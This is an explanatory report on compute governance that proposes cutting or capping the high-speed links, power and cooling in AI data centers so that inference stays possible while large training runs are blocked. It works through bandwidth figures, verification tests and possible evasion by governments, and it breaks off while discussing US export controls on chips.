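# Removing cluster networks, power and cooling from data centers to block large AI training runs

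## What exactly would be removed, and who has proposed it?

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers where tens of thousands of specialised chips work as one machine. This requires very fast links between the chips, enough power for a small city, and cooling equipment. Several researchers have proposed that an international agreement to restrain AI could have operators cut these links, or slow them drastically, and leave the chips in place. A site could then still run existing models but could not train a large new one in any reasonable time. A harsher version would also remove power and cooling equipment, though almost nobody has written about that.

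The approach is a form of compute governance, which tries to steer AI development through the hardware it needs ("compute" means computing capacity). Unlike a plan to destroy hardware, it leaves the chips intact, and everyday use of AI depends on them.

### From chip to substation

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, analyzed the design of a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size that several leading companies were then competing to build. Newer chips have since come out, but such sites still have the same basic layers, and people in the field still measure computing capacity in H100s.

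An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts. Eight of them share a server with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, which add roughly 575 watts per chip. Within the server, the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection and the fastest in the data center. Servers are stacked in racks, and in newer designs NVLink connects the chips across the whole rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 chips through a dense copper backplane, so the rack behaves almost like one very large server.

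Beyond the rack, data travels through switches. Each chip has a network card cabled to a "leaf" switch, and leaf switches connect to "spine" switches, so any chip can reach any other in a few hops. Copper cable works over about three metres. Longer links need optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert the signal to or from light. Cheap transceivers reach about 50 metres, and those that reach 500 metres to two kilometres can cost two and a half times as much. In one common layout, the links between the chips and their leaf switches alone use 98,304 transceivers. A crew removing the network would spend much of its time on parts like these.

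Operators divide a site of this size into "islands", with full-speed links inside each island and slower links between them, because linking every pair of chips at full speed would take extra layers of switches, each needing another layer of expensive optics. Meta's design for clusters of up to 32,000 chips had eight islands, and the links between them ran at one-seventh the speed of the links within them. When Patel and Nishball wrote, no single building had room for a new load of this size, so a 100,000-chip cluster generally meant several buildings on one campus, connected by long-range optics.

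Besides the fast chip-to-chip network, which engineers call the back end, a site has a more ordinary Ethernet network, the front end, which brings in data and loads models. Treaty drafters could easily overlook the front end, but companies have already trained models over it. Patel and Nishball describe one major firm that uses its front-end Ethernet to train across several separate clusters, each linked internally by InfiniBand (a type of high-speed network). Google does the same whenever a training run outgrows its largest tightly linked group of 8,960 chips. If inspectors checked only that the back end had been removed, companies could still train over the front end.

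The computing equipment at a 100,000-chip site needs about 150 megawatts, five times as much as El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Power arrives from the grid at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then passes through switchgear and distribution units to the racks. Batteries and generators provide backup. Almost all of the power ends up as heat, which fans or liquid loops move to chillers or cooling towers outside. Patel and Nishball put the site's yearly consumption at 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of about 181 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses presumably account for most of the roughly 30 megawatts beyond what the computing equipment needs.

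### Training a model and running one

The AI models at issue consist of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. Training sets these weights, beginning with a long phase called pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and used about 20,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 newer H100 chips could do the same training in four days.

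To use that many chips at once, developers give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, which takes seconds, each group runs its share through the model, measures the errors and computes a gradient. The gradient contains one correction for every weight, so it is about as large as the model itself. All the groups must then pool their gradients before the next step can start, so slow pooling delays the whole run.

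Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A group of chips takes in a prompt and returns text, regardless of what other copies of the model are doing. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) base their whole case on this difference from training, which they estimate at roughly a hundred-thousandfold in data per second for DeepSeek-R1. Chips within a group still need fast links because a large model does not fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, does not fit at its usual precision even on a server of eight H100s. The proposals therefore leave fast links inside small groups of chips, known as pods, and restrict what passes between pods.

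Reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows pre-training, is a partial exception. The model makes many attempts at tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to the scores. Making the attempts is inference, so a large part of RL can proceed over slow links.

### Three versions of the measure

The mildest version leaves every cable in place and limits how fast data can pass through it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest account in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They divide a data center into pods of about 128 chips, the number over which Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B for most of its pre-training. A networking device with a physical switch sits at the edge of each pod. In one position data flows at normal speed, and in the other at about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which is enough for text but far too slow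 for gradients. Security cameras and occasional inspections confirm the position of the switch, and a metal enclosure around the pod could block signals from any hidden radio transmitter. Loading a model the size of Llama at the slow setting would take about 75 days, so the operator would briefly get the fast setting at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. Large training runs would still be possible, but Scher and Thiergart aim to make them something like a hundred times slower, reasoning that few governments would then attempt them.

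Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a weaker variant that leaves traffic between servers uncapped. The operator installs monitoring software that reports the traffic and raises an alarm when it exceeds an agreed level. This may be enough for a company that wants to reassure a regulator, but it relies on honest reports, which a government that intends to cheat may not provide.

The first method that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer lists in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is removing the high-speed links altogether. Technicians would replace the cables between racks with copper connections that run at ordinary internet speeds, around 100 megabytes per second. That is 800 megabits per second (Mb/s), or 800 times Scher and Thiergart's limit, and they cite researchers who trained a small model efficiently over links of 500 Mb/s. Removal on its own would therefore probably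 not be enough. Clymer lists a cap as a separate method and sets it at 0.8 Mb/s per rack, close to the figure Scher and Thiergart reached by different reasoning.

Removing equipment takes longer to reverse than switching it off. An operator can restore a switched-off network in moments, but if the cables, transceivers and switches have been taken out of the building, the operator has to get them back, install them and test them.

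How much of the network could be removed depends on the hardware. A 128-chip pod of H100s takes sixteen servers spread over several racks, so some of the switches and cables between racks would have to stay. In newer racks, the chips already share a backplane, so each rack is a natural pod and every fast link leaving it could be removed. Clymer doubts that anyone could practically police the backplane itself, but that would be unnecessary with these racks.

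The most drastic version would also remove power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, switchgear, chillers and pumps, from large sites. Cutting off all electricity to a site would prevent training there, but it would also stop existing models from running. To keep those models in service, the owners would have to move the chips to smaller sites, or the large site would have to keep part of its supply. Patel and Nishball's figures come to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a 150-megawatt site cut back to 15 megawatts could still run about 10,000 H100s, and those chips could train models as well as before. Because power limits how many chips can run in one place but not what they compute, this version would have to supplement limits on the links, not replace them.

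There appears to be no published proposal to remove power or cooling under an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists mechanisms for a worldwide pause in AI training, from limits built into chips to quotas on chip production, but does not include removing power or cooling. The closest suggestion comes from Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, in an Associated Press article, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). She mentioned regulation to limit data centers' access to electricity, water and other resources as one way to promote a slowdown. That would restrict what a site may draw, but it would not involve dismantling a substation in front of foreign inspectors. Nobody seems to have worked out which parts would be removed, where they would be stored or who would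 check. Any analysis of this version therefore has to rest on how the equipment works and how long it takes to replace.

### Why choose a step that is slow to undo?

A government tempted to break an agreement will consider how far it could get before the others respond. That depends partly on the recovery time, which runs from the decision to break the agreement until a large training run could start again. If the equipment has only been switched off, a run could be under way the same day. If it has been removed, the government must first rebuild, probably in view of satellites and inspectors, which gives the other parties time to protest, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. The breakout time includes both the recovery time and the training run itself.

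Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the adjustable networking equipment in their design would make a treaty "very easy" to break after a change in domestic priorities, and they cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An agreement meant to last decades would need something more permanent. They add that limits built into chips would not survive decades of open defiance either, because a determined state would eventually make its own chips.

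They also see this flexibility as an advantage. If large training runs became safe, governments could lift the limits quickly, and a state may be readier to join if it knows it can leave. That seems right for a short pause, where an easy exit does little harm and may be needed to get states to sign. It is much less persuasive for an agreement that has to outlast an election or a change of leadership. A step that is slow to reverse also has to be about equally slow for every country, because a country that makes its own transceivers and transformers gives up less by removing them than one that imports them.

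### How the idea developed

Networking equipment first came up in this literature as a possible way around chip monitoring. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considered how governments could verify rules on large training runs by monitoring data-center chips, and worried in an appendix that developers might turn to consumer graphics cards instead. Those cards were poor for large-scale training because their connections were much slower, but high-capacity switches could make up the difference. One possible answer was to regulate the switches.

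A year later, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed controlling chips through their network connections. In their "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips in its pod, and its bandwidth to anything outside is restricted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that NVLink already supplies the fast connections within a pod. The enforced restriction on bandwidth outside the pod does not exist yet. A limit built into the chip would also not affect chips already in use, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones.

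In their November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart credit Kulp and colleagues and move the limit from the chip to the equipment around it. This makes it possible to retrofit existing data centers, which they thought feasible in under two years. Inspectors would need to enter the building, but they would not need to see a company's algorithms, weights or data, the secrets that companies and governments would fight hardest to protect. Scher and Thiergart also briefly mention that simply unplugging cables would work, but set it aside as possibly undesirable in the long term.

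Al Ramiah and colleagues considered both forms the following year and were noticeably less enthusiastic. They thought low-speed cables or physical separation of pods could be introduced fairly quickly, and expected limits built into the chip itself to take years. But researchers at Google DeepMind had already shown that training could work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues concluded that fixed sets might quickly become less useful, and recommended them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing.

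Clymer's essay, which uses figures for late 2025, describes an emergency in which AI has become obviously frightening and governments want to slow it down with whatever they can install soon. In that situation, Clymer views the crude option more favorably than Scher and Thiergart did, and thinks governments could securely remove or cap the links with a year of lead time. But Clymer doubts that either step would slow training much, because a developer could generate RL attempts on its declared chips and compute the updates in a hidden data center with perhaps 5 percent of its capacity. Clymer therefore treats limits on communication as a base for stricter checks, such as wiping memory frequently or recomputing a sample of outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them.

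By mid-2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had built a small working version of the cap, and another group, Amodo, had separately built one that limits bandwidth for each tray of chips. Over three years, the proposals have moved from the design of future chips to equipment that technicians could install or remove in existing buildings. This shift has made the measure quicker to impose, and also quicker to reverse unless the parts leave the site.

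### The politics in 2026

Current diplomacy is nowhere near an agreement to remove cables from data centers, although the idea of a negotiated slowdown has become respectable. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei set out a range of international agreements, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, through shared testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a pause, which he called the hardest to achieve. Removing cluster networks would be near the most demanding end of that range. President Trump dismissed the proposal the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote him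 as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. President Xi spent the same weekend promoting a China-led open-source AI network, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Hsiao also notes that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. The two governments have a bilateral dialogue on AI, and the think tank IFP has urged Washington to use it to prepare verification measures. That preparation would have to come before any agreement to remove cluster networks, since neither side is likely to disable its own clusters without a way to check the other's.

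## Why would cutting the links stop training but not use?

Chips that share one copy of a model exchange intermediate results during both training and inference, but separate copies exchange gradients only during training. If each copy fits inside its own pod, cutting the fast links between pods blocks the exchange of gradients but not the exchange of intermediate results that inference needs.

### How developers divide a model among chips

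A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that Scher and Thiergart use as their example, has 126 layers. Between layers, each token is represented by a long list of numbers called its activations. In Llama, this list has 16,384 entries and takes up about 33 kilobytes, while identifying the token itself takes only a little over two bytes. Most traffic inside a copy of the model consists of activations, which is why the copy needs such fast links.

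Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. Each chip does part of the same multiplication, and the chips then exchange their partial results to combine them. In *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) count four of these exchanges in each layer, or about 500 for one pass through Llama. The chips have to wait for each exchange to finish, so Meta kept tensor parallelism inside single servers of eight chips connected by NVLink.

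Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages. Each group of chips works through its own layers and sends the activations to the next group. In training, a matching set of corrections later travels back. Data moves between groups only at the boundaries between stages, so ordinary network links between servers are fast enough. Meta used 16 stages for Llama.

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 are often too big for one server. Each layer contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and any one token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism, which suits these models, puts some of the experts on each chip, and software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that experts are chosen at every layer for every token, so the chips exchange activations constantly.

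In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The groups communicate only once per training step, to combine gradients and collect the updated weights. They exchange an enormous amount of data, but much of the transfer can happen while the chips are computing. Chu and colleagues therefore put this traffic on the outermost and slowest links in the cluster.

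Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, running 128 copies of the model at once, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each copy was split across 128 chips using eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages. A boundary around each group of 128 chips would keep all the tensor and pipeline traffic inside, and only the data-parallel traffic would cross it.

Inference can also use several servers for one request. Meta (2025) splits very long prompts among servers, a method called context parallelism, and took 77 seconds to process a million tokens with Llama. For the 128,000-token version of this test, Meta cites 16 servers, which hold exactly 128 chips. Its example for ten-million-token prompts uses 32 servers, which would not fit in a 128-chip pod, so a pod limit would disadvantage users with prompts this long.

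### Why copies must exchange gradients

If each of the 128 copies of Llama applied only its own gradients, the developer would end up with 128 different models, each trained on less than 1 percent of the text. Averaging the gradients keeps the copies identical and lets each one learn from all of the text.

This requires moving a lot of data because the size of a gradient depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text. In one step, each group of 128 chips processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, about 278 kilobytes in all. The resulting gradient was roughly 812 gigabytes, nearly three million times as large. Faster chips do not change this ratio because they process text and produce gradients faster by the same factor.

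In inference the weights stay fixed, so the copies have nothing to reconcile.

An isolated pod can still train a model, but slowly. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s would need about 23 years to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B. All 16,384 chips together could do the same work in a little over two months if they ran without interruption.

### Deriving the 1 Mb/s cap

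Scher and Thiergart calculate that Meta's cluster could complete one training step, which covered about 16 million tokens and required roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in 6.2 seconds. If each correction takes two bytes, every pod has to send 812 GB and receive the same amount in that time, or 131 GB/s in each direction. Meta actually used four bytes per correction when combining gradients, to avoid rounding errors, so the real traffic was heavier.

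The estimate for inference scales Meta's reported speed of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips up to 40,000 for a pod of 128. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify any token, and the pod needs about 85 KB/s coming in. Replies are slower to generate and need only about 17 KB/s going out. A separate check, based on how fast a pod read text during training, gives 45 KB/s. Gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the highest of these token figures.

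A cap almost anywhere in that gap would still make ordinary data-parallel training impractically slow. If each exchange took 60 seconds, the run would take about ten times as long. Over the 100 MB/s copper connections that Clymer suggests, each exchange would take more than two hours, and the run would take about 1,300 times as long.

Scher and Thiergart set a much lower cap because some training methods communicate far less. They assume that a developer could cut the traffic ten-thousandfold, to 13.1 MB/s. Slowing even that run by a factor of 100 would require a cap of about 131 KB/s, and they choose 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. This leaves a wide margin against training but a thin one for inference, since 125 KB/s is only about 47% more than the 85 KB/s that users need. They call the figure an illustration and say that setting real limits would require detailed work with AI developers.

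### Loading the model

Loading Llama at the slow setting takes 75 days. At two bytes each, its weights take up 812 GB, the same as a gradient, and transferring that much data at 125 KB/s takes 6.5 million seconds. One standard network link of 400 gigabits per second could do it in 16 seconds.

Pods could exchange gradients during the brief fast periods that Scher and Thiergart allow for loading. Some low-communication methods let copies of a model train separately for long stretches between exchanges, so a switch that opened in both directions every two days could undo much of the cap's intended effect.

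Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. They suggest that the operator place the weights on a server the inspectors trust, so that someone can confirm the model is approved before it goes into the pod. They also mention allowing rare bursts, or limiting the total data transferred over a longer period. The trusted server looks like the strongest of these options, particularly if the outward link stays slow. A pod that cannot send its gradients out cannot contribute much to a shared run, and inspectors who check the incoming weights can stop the operator from loading an updated model.

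### Spreading one model across many pods

A developer could also try to evade the cap with pipeline parallelism, putting successive layers in different pods and telling inspectors that the pods were answering users. The pods would then exchange activations and the corrections sent back, instead of full gradients. For Llama, these take about 31,000 times as much data as the tokens themselves, a much smaller ratio than 1.5 million.

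Scher and Thiergart test this with 128 pods of 128 H100s, arranged as a single pipeline for a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To favour the cheater, they assume unusually short lists of activations, each with 5,000 16-bit numbers. Each token then requires 80,000 bits, so a 1 Mb/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Corrections sent back over the same links would roughly halve that. Even if the developer compressed the data a hundredfold, the pipeline would process only 1,250 tokens per second. Meta's cluster processed about 2.6 million per second, so they estimate that training would be about 2,000 times slower.

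That comparison works for a model of Llama's size split thinly across the pods. It overstates the cap's effect if the model really is 128 times deeper, because each token then needs about 128 times as much computing. Even with a perfect network, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second, so the cap would slow them by a factor of 16 in the compressed case, or about 32 with the returning corrections included. The scheme is still unattractive, but mostly because of the model's odd shape. With Llama's computing budget, so large a model would train on only about 120 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta calculated was needed for a model of ordinary depth, and the run would take three years or more under the cap. Scher and Thiergart also warn that activations grow more slowly than models do, so pipelines across pods need relatively less communication as models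 get larger.

### Newer systems exceed the cap

The inference number is the least reliable one in the derivation. Scher and Thiergart had to extrapolate it from 16 chips because little public data existed on large inference clusters, and they named this as a major source of error. Later figures show their estimate was much too low.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, a 72-chip rack then needs about 1.4 MB/s, or 11 Mb/s, which is eleven times the cap. It is also slightly above their own proposed default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, which they tested on four older chips. The assumed speed is reasonable, since SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, measured 11,500 to 12,500 tokens per second per chip on recent racks when each user received 93 tokens per second. When each user received 162, the chips' total output was less than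 half as high, so an operator who offers faster replies needs less bandwidth.

The cap also fails on the H100, the chip it was designed around. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, processed 52,300 input tokens per second on each eight-chip server. Sixteen such servers would take in about 14 Mb/s, some 20 times Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the same number of chips. Much of the difference comes from the model, because DeepSeek uses only a small part of its weights for each token and Llama uses all of them.

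Figures from real use are similar to those benchmark results. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) relays figures that DeepSeek published for one day of its service, which handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on about 1,800 chips similar to the H100. Averaged over the day, 128 of those chips took in about 8.4 Mb/s and sent out about 2.3 Mb/s.

For newer racks, the table also uses NVIDIA's published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and speeds for the 72-chip GB200 rack from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). The table converts all speeds to megabits per second at 17 bits per token. The LMSYS rows assume that every chip in the pod is reading prompts, which is the most demanding case.

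| Pod and model | Source of the speed | Tokens per second | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, Llama 3.1 405B | Scher and Thiergart | 40,000 | 0.7 Mb/s |
| 128 H100-class chips, DeepSeek, daily average | Analytics Vidhya | 500,000 | 8.4 Mb/s |
| 72-chip GB300 rack, DeepSeek-R1 | NVIDIA | 676,000 | 11.5 Mb/s |
| 128 H100s, DeepSeek | LMSYS | 837,000 | 14 Mb/s |
| 72-chip Vera Rubin rack, DeepSeek-R1 | NVIDIA | 1,183,000 | 20 Mb/s |
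| 72-chip GB200 rack, DeepSeek | LMSYS | 1,883,000 | 32 Mb/s |

These figures include only tokens. Many operators now use separate chips for reading prompts and writing replies, and the first group must send its stored intermediate results, which are far larger than text, to the second. DeepSeek also saves such results on disk and reused them for more than half of its input tokens that day. Under a cap, both groups of chips and the saved results would have to be in the same pod.

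### What Google's traffic suggests

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer uses Google's traffic to estimate how much bandwidth a rack needs to serve users. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing capacity equal to about 3 million H100s, with roughly 100 H100-equivalents in a rack. Clymer's result is 12 billion tokens per rack per second, but all of Google's racks together handled only about 185 million tokens per second. The correct answer is about 6,200 tokens per rack per second, or 12 KB/s. The essay's bandwidth figure of 20 KB/s is close to this, so the error in the token count has little effect on the argument.

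Clymer's essay gives the proposed cap as 100 KB/s in one place and 100 Kb/s, an eighth as much, in another. The larger figure is about eight times the average for a Google rack, while the smaller is almost equal to that average and would leave no room for busy periods. The essay also lists the fast cables between racks at 400 GB/s, but their usual speed is 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s.

Google's traffic has since grown much faster than its hardware. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* put the monthly total at 1.3 quadrillion by autumn 2025, up from 480 trillion, and Fortune (2026) reported 3.2 quadrillion for May 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents. At that capacity, the May traffic works out to about 25,000 tokens per second for every 100 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 Mb/s, four times the earlier average.

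That average is still below 1 Mb/s, but it would be a poor basis for a cap because it includes chips that were training models, doing other work or standing idle. DeepSeek's daily figures show that a rack that spends its time serving users carries much more traffic.

### Choosing a workable limit

With a cap of 1 Mb/s, an efficient operator would have to run its chips far below capacity. Raising the cap solves that problem but makes cheating easier. If a pod of 128 H100s were allowed 14 Mb/s, the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted would shrink to about sevenfold, under their assumption about low-communication training. A training run of a little over two months would then take about 16 months, which a determined government might well accept.

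Separate limits for each direction would restore some of the cap's effect on training. Users send in more text than they get back, but a training pod has to send out as much as it receives. In the SGLang team's H100 test, replies were only about 6 Mb/s for 128 chips. Capping outbound traffic at that level would make low-communication training roughly 17 times slower. DeepSeek's actual output of 2.3 Mb/s would allow a stricter cap, which would make training about 45 times slower.

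Compression could help more, since Scher and Thiergart think that tokens could probably shrink from 17 bits to less than one. At one bit each, even the SGLang team's input would fit under 1 Mb/s. But compression that strong would probably require a language model at each end to predict the text, which would use up computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart also suggest smaller pods for operators who want very high throughput. Making pods smaller would be easy with separate servers but much harder with racks whose 72 chips share one backplane.

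Any fixed number will also become outdated quickly. In September 2025, NVIDIA listed 5,842 tokens per second for each GB300 chip on DeepSeek-R1. In the later results behind the table, the same type of chip reached about 9,400, and each Vera Rubin chip about 16,400. An agreement would do better to specify how inspectors calculate the cap from the installed chips and the models they serve, and to require regular updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let operators who can show that their inference needs a higher threshold negotiate one. Inspectors would have to test such claims themselves, because an operator planning to cheat would have an incentive to exaggerate.

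## What have hardware tests and export controls shown?

Scher and Thiergart calculated their cap without testing it on hardware. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on only four chips. US export rules had already caused a much larger, unintended test of slow links. The rules led Nvidia to sell China chips with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained one of the world's leading models on those chips.

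### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link between the servers could carry 12.5 GB/s each way. The chips inside each server had no NVLink and exchanged data at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. A100s in a production training cluster have roughly twenty times that bandwidth.

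To simulate cheating, they trained two small language models across both servers. They trained the first, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights), for 400 steps. The second was a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a model divided into experts. Their software split each model across all four chips, so the servers had to swap weights as well as gradients at every step. A cheat who kept a full copy of the model on each server would need somewhat less traffic.

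The tests of permitted use had Llama 2 70B answer written prompts, Stable Diffusion XL make 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, and a model called Wan 2.2 make five-second videos. A small program on each server sent network counter readings to a database every 15 seconds. The readings covered bytes and packets moving between servers, bytes moving inside each server, and a running total. The database could raise an alarm when traffic passed a threshold.

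| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.01 MB/s |

Video needed less bandwidth than still images, because the chips worked for a long time on each clip before sending it.

The text figure was measured under a light load. In the comparison of text with images, the servers received one request every two seconds, far fewer than a commercial service receives. By DeepSeek's published figures, 128 of its chips take in about 1 MB/s on an average day, a hundred times what these servers handled. Training traffic also grows with the size of the cluster, so the very large gap between training and text generation probably remains in larger clusters. The threshold is harder to carry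 over, because a limit that suits four old chips is a poor guide to what a full rack should be allowed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the image test partly to see whether images would exceed the limit, and on their cluster they did not. But at most four chips produced the test's 0.7 MB/s of traffic. If traffic grows in proportion, a pod of 128 chips as old as those would need at least 22 MB/s, about 180 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s. An agreement would have to give image services a separate allowance, make them compress their images much more, or accept that they run slowly.

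### Where the alarm would go off

They propose two alarms for their cluster based on these results. One goes off when traffic between servers stays above 1 MB/s, and the other when the total passes 2 GB in an hour. They say 1 MB/s would also work as a hard cap.

The hourly limit is the stricter of the two, since 2 GB an hour averages only 0.56 MB/s. Image generation sustained at its peak rate would exceed it after about 48 minutes. Loading a model would also exceed it, as happened at the start of the otherwise compliant text run.

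Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to get around the alarms. They trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, and had the two servers pool their changes only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and it came in bursts separated by long gaps instead of a steady stream. The bursts still triggered the alarm because each one ran at well over a hundred times the threshold.

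That success is limited evidence, because the program sent its data as fast as the network allowed and made no effort to look like inference. A more patient cheat could have sent the same 100 GB slowly, taking about 28 hours at 1 MB/s or 50 hours at 2 GB an hour. The ordinary run's 10 TB would take nearly four months at 1 MB/s. For a model this small, then, a cap that adds months of transfer time to ordinary training would add only a day or two to a low-communication run.

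Training larger models is harder to hide. At two bytes per weight, one full exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is 1.34 TB, which would take more than two weeks at 1 MB/s. The small test therefore makes evasion look easier than it would be for a frontier model. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who call their own attempt naive, did not try compressing the data, as a serious cheater would.

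The paper lists many other weaknesses. Each model fit on one or two chips, so the test left out most of the ways large services divide a model. It did not cover reinforcement learning or LoRA, a technique that trains only a small fraction of the weights and so sends much less data. It also excluded the everyday experiments that use a large share of a developer's chips, and scientific work such as weather simulation. The monitor tracked the main Ethernet card and the connections inside the server, but a real site has other network cards and a separate management network.

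The most serious problem is that the party under inspection controls the monitoring software, which runs on its own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could falsify the readings, let alone a government. They suggest security chips that sign the readings, which would make tampering harder, but the inspector would still need to know that the monitor covers every link. They think the software would at least be easy to install, taking a company's engineers a couple of person-weeks.

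### Moving the limit into separate hardware

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has worked on a version that would be harder to fake. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 it built a prototype that limits bandwidth for each tray, a flat rack drawer that holds a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The card sits between the tray and the rest of the network, so in principle it can limit traffic even if someone has altered the server's software. Inspectors would still have to control the card's own software and make sure that no other cable led out of the tray.

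Amodo seems to have published very little about this prototype. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a different pilot on a rack of H200 chips, in which network taps copy the traffic so that other machines can redo some of the work and check the results. The firm also lists work on power analysis and memory wiping but does not mention a bandwidth limiter.

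*Fides*, an open-source project modelled on the same verification plans, relays a status report in which Amodo graded "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started. This account is second-hand, and its grade counts add up to 18 for 17 projects. Both accounts could be true if Amodo has a bench prototype but has not started on equipment fit for a data center. No speeds or attempts to break the prototype have been published, so it is little more than evidence that someone can build a tray-level limiter.

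In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the startup Lucid Computing proposes putting limiters at the edge of each rack, though it has yet to build them. Each rack of 72 GB200 chips could send and receive 125 MB/s, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Lucid set this cap by estimating the heaviest load from honest use, then at least doubling it to leave room. Text would need only 5 or 6 MB/s, including the overhead of encryption and packaging, but users who submit a lot of images could push a rack to between 30 and 60 MB/s.

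Because the cap is so generous, Lucid's design has to rely on memory instead. A rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory attached to its chips. Lucid estimates that the largest current models have about 6 trillion weights, and considers a cheater who wants to train one ten times larger. Training that model would take about 480 TB of memory, so each copy would have to span at least 36 racks, with activations constantly crossing the slow links between them. A router would also send each incoming request to a random rack, so in a group of 100 racks, a message meant for a particular rack would reach it about 1% of the time.

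Lucid estimates that because of all this, the training run would need at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. An AI research tool produced the calculation. Raising the cap would reduce the multiple proportionally, to 35 at 1,250 MB/s.

The estimate applies only to models much larger than today's. By Lucid's formula, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 5.4 TB of memory, so each rack could hold a complete copy and train it. Sending a full set of gradients at 125 MB/s would take three hours, so the cap would barely slow racks that trained alone for most of the day and pooled their results a few times. Lucid concedes that its guarantees are weaker below the current frontier. Governments that only want to stop models from getting bigger might accept that, but stopping new training runs of any serious size would require a much tighter limit.

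Better evidence may come from a testbed that Lucid already runs on racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid also plans to build its traffic limiter and have attackers test it on a partner's cluster.

### The chips Nvidia slowed down for China

Export controls provide a different kind of evidence, from a full-sized training run by a company that badly wanted it to succeed. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that crossed thresholds for both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The department set the second threshold at 600 GB/s, counting both directions together.

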